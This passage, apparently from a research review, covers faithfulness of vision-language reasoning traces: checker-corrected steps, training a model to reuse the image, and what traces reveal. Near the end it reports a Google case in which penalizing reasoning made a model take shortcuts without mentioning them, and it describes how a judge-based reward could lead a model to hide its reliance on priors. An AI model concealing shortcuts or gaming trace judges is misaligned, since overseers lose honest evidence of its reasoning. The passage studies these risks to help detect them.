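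Neither penalty checks the content of the trace, so a confident trace that wrongly puts the kettle in front of the mug could avoid both. The second penalty might remove a useful warning, because uncertainty may rise late in a trace when the model notices a conflict and reconsiders. The researchers had also discarded training traces with too much reconsideration. Some of that reconsideration was surely unproductive, but a reader could mistake the smoother traces for better-supported ones.

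### Rewriting false steps

Developers can also correct a trace while the model is writing it, without any training. Uppaal and colleagues had a second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, check the perception steps for claims that don't match the picture. When Claude found one, the original model received a prompt describing the problem, tried that step again up to three times, and then continued from the corrected text. For example, if a trace mentions a dog in a picture that has none, the new sentence might say there are no animals.

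They tested this with ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, on a set of perception questions called MMVP.

| Model that checked the steps | False perception steps (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 35.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1 | 32.0 |
| ThinkLite-VL itself | 6.5 | 33.3 |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B removed almost as many false steps as Claude, but accuracy fell below its original level. Truer descriptions don't necessarily produce better answers, even in the same model on the same questions. These differences are only a few points, so some may be due to chance.

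Claude 4 Sonnet, which is closely related to the best-performing checker, produced the final measure of false steps. The two Claude models agreed on almost every step in a separate test, so a relation that both misread would stay in the trace and count as true.

Correcting a step can also give the model the answer. Suppose ThinkLite-VL writes that the kettle covers the mug, and the checker rejects the sentence. Only one plausible alternative remains, so the model can write it without using the picture again. The corrected sentence may well determine the answer, because open-weight models tend to follow what they have written. The trace would then contain a true sentence that influenced the answer but reflected the checker's reading of the picture rather than the model's. The rejected sentence would have shown that the model misread the scene, so developers who use this method should keep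 the rejected steps as well as the final trace.

### Training a model to look again

Earlier tests had shown that Qwen3-VL-8B hardly used the picture once it had written down a spatial relation. In a pilot with this one model, Zhang took traces the model had written about newly drawn scenes, removed their conclusions, and trained the model to answer according to the picture when given these traces. The training adjusted the model only for its choice of answer letter, not for the traces it wrote.

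Each of the two versions had 5,040 examples. In the "matched" version, every trace came with the picture it described, and the trace contradicted the right answer only when the model had made a mistake, in about 13% of cases. In the "swapped" version, each trace appeared once with its own picture and once with that picture's twin or mirror image, so the trace contradicted the right answer in half of the examples.

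| Test | Before training | Matched version | Swapped version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image effect with the trace fixed, photographs of pasted objects (points) | 2.9 | 51.7 | 58.9 |
| Image effect with the trace fixed, mirrored photographs (points) | 1.3 | 90.7 | 93.4 |
| Accuracy without a trace, 4,015 natural-image questions (%) | 81.3 | 84.4 | 84.2 |
| Accuracy without a trace, 767 separate questions (%) | 70.7 | 70.0 | 68.8 |
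| Change in accuracy from writing a trace, main question set (points) | −3.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Answers that follow the text when the picture is gray, pasted objects (%) | 96.3 | 83.7 | 65.6 |
| Answers that follow the text when the picture is gray, mirrored photographs (%) | 100.0 | 95.9 | 57.1 |

Training on drawings was enough to make the model use photographs again, and writing a trace no longer lowered its accuracy. The matched version did this almost as well as the swapped one with few contradictory examples. It still usually followed the text when the picture was blank, whereas the swapped version made the model rely less on its text in general. On the separate questions, with the original traces held fixed, the swapped version kept 92.8% of the answers that had been right both with and without a trace, compared with 98.9% before training.

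The result comes from one model, tested mostly on familiar kinds of question. The mirrored photographs show that the skill carries over from drawings to photographs, but not whether it carries over to new kinds of question, because the training included questions about left and right in the same form as the test.

This is an improvement for a user who wants the right answer, but someone who reads the trace to learn why the model gave that answer may be worse off. The model can still write that the kettle is in front, look at the picture again, and answer "the mug". The reader can at least see that contradiction. When the trace and the answer agree, the reader can no longer assume that the answer came from the trace, because the model may have taken it from the picture. Zhang's pilot makes the answer depend more on the picture by making it depend less on the trace, so improving the model's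 use of the picture can reduce causal faithfulness.

### When training changes what a trace admits

Training pressure can also lead a model to disclose less in its trace. Google reported an accidental example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this to explain why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

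The case is not specific to pictures, and it doesn't show that every method in this section has the same effect, because training a model to write boxes is different from punishing it for admitting something. The risk is greatest when a judge's opinion of the trace becomes part of the reward. Sousa and colleagues propose a step in this direction, since their scene graphs would let a program reward the reasoning as well as the answer.

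With such a reward, a judge like SpatialChain's would mark down the sentence "people usually keep the kettle at the back" because it cites no spatial evidence. The model could raise its score by relying on the overlap between the mug and kettle. It could also keep relying on what is usual in kitchens and replace the sentence with a description of the overlap. If the mug really is in front, that description is true and the trace gets full marks either way. In the second case, the reader has lost the one sentence that showed the model was relying on a language prior.

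Paired tests with a planted hint, run before and after training, could distinguish these outcomes. If the hint changes as many answers after training as before but fewer traces mention it, the traces have become worse evidence, even if a judge gives them higher scores.
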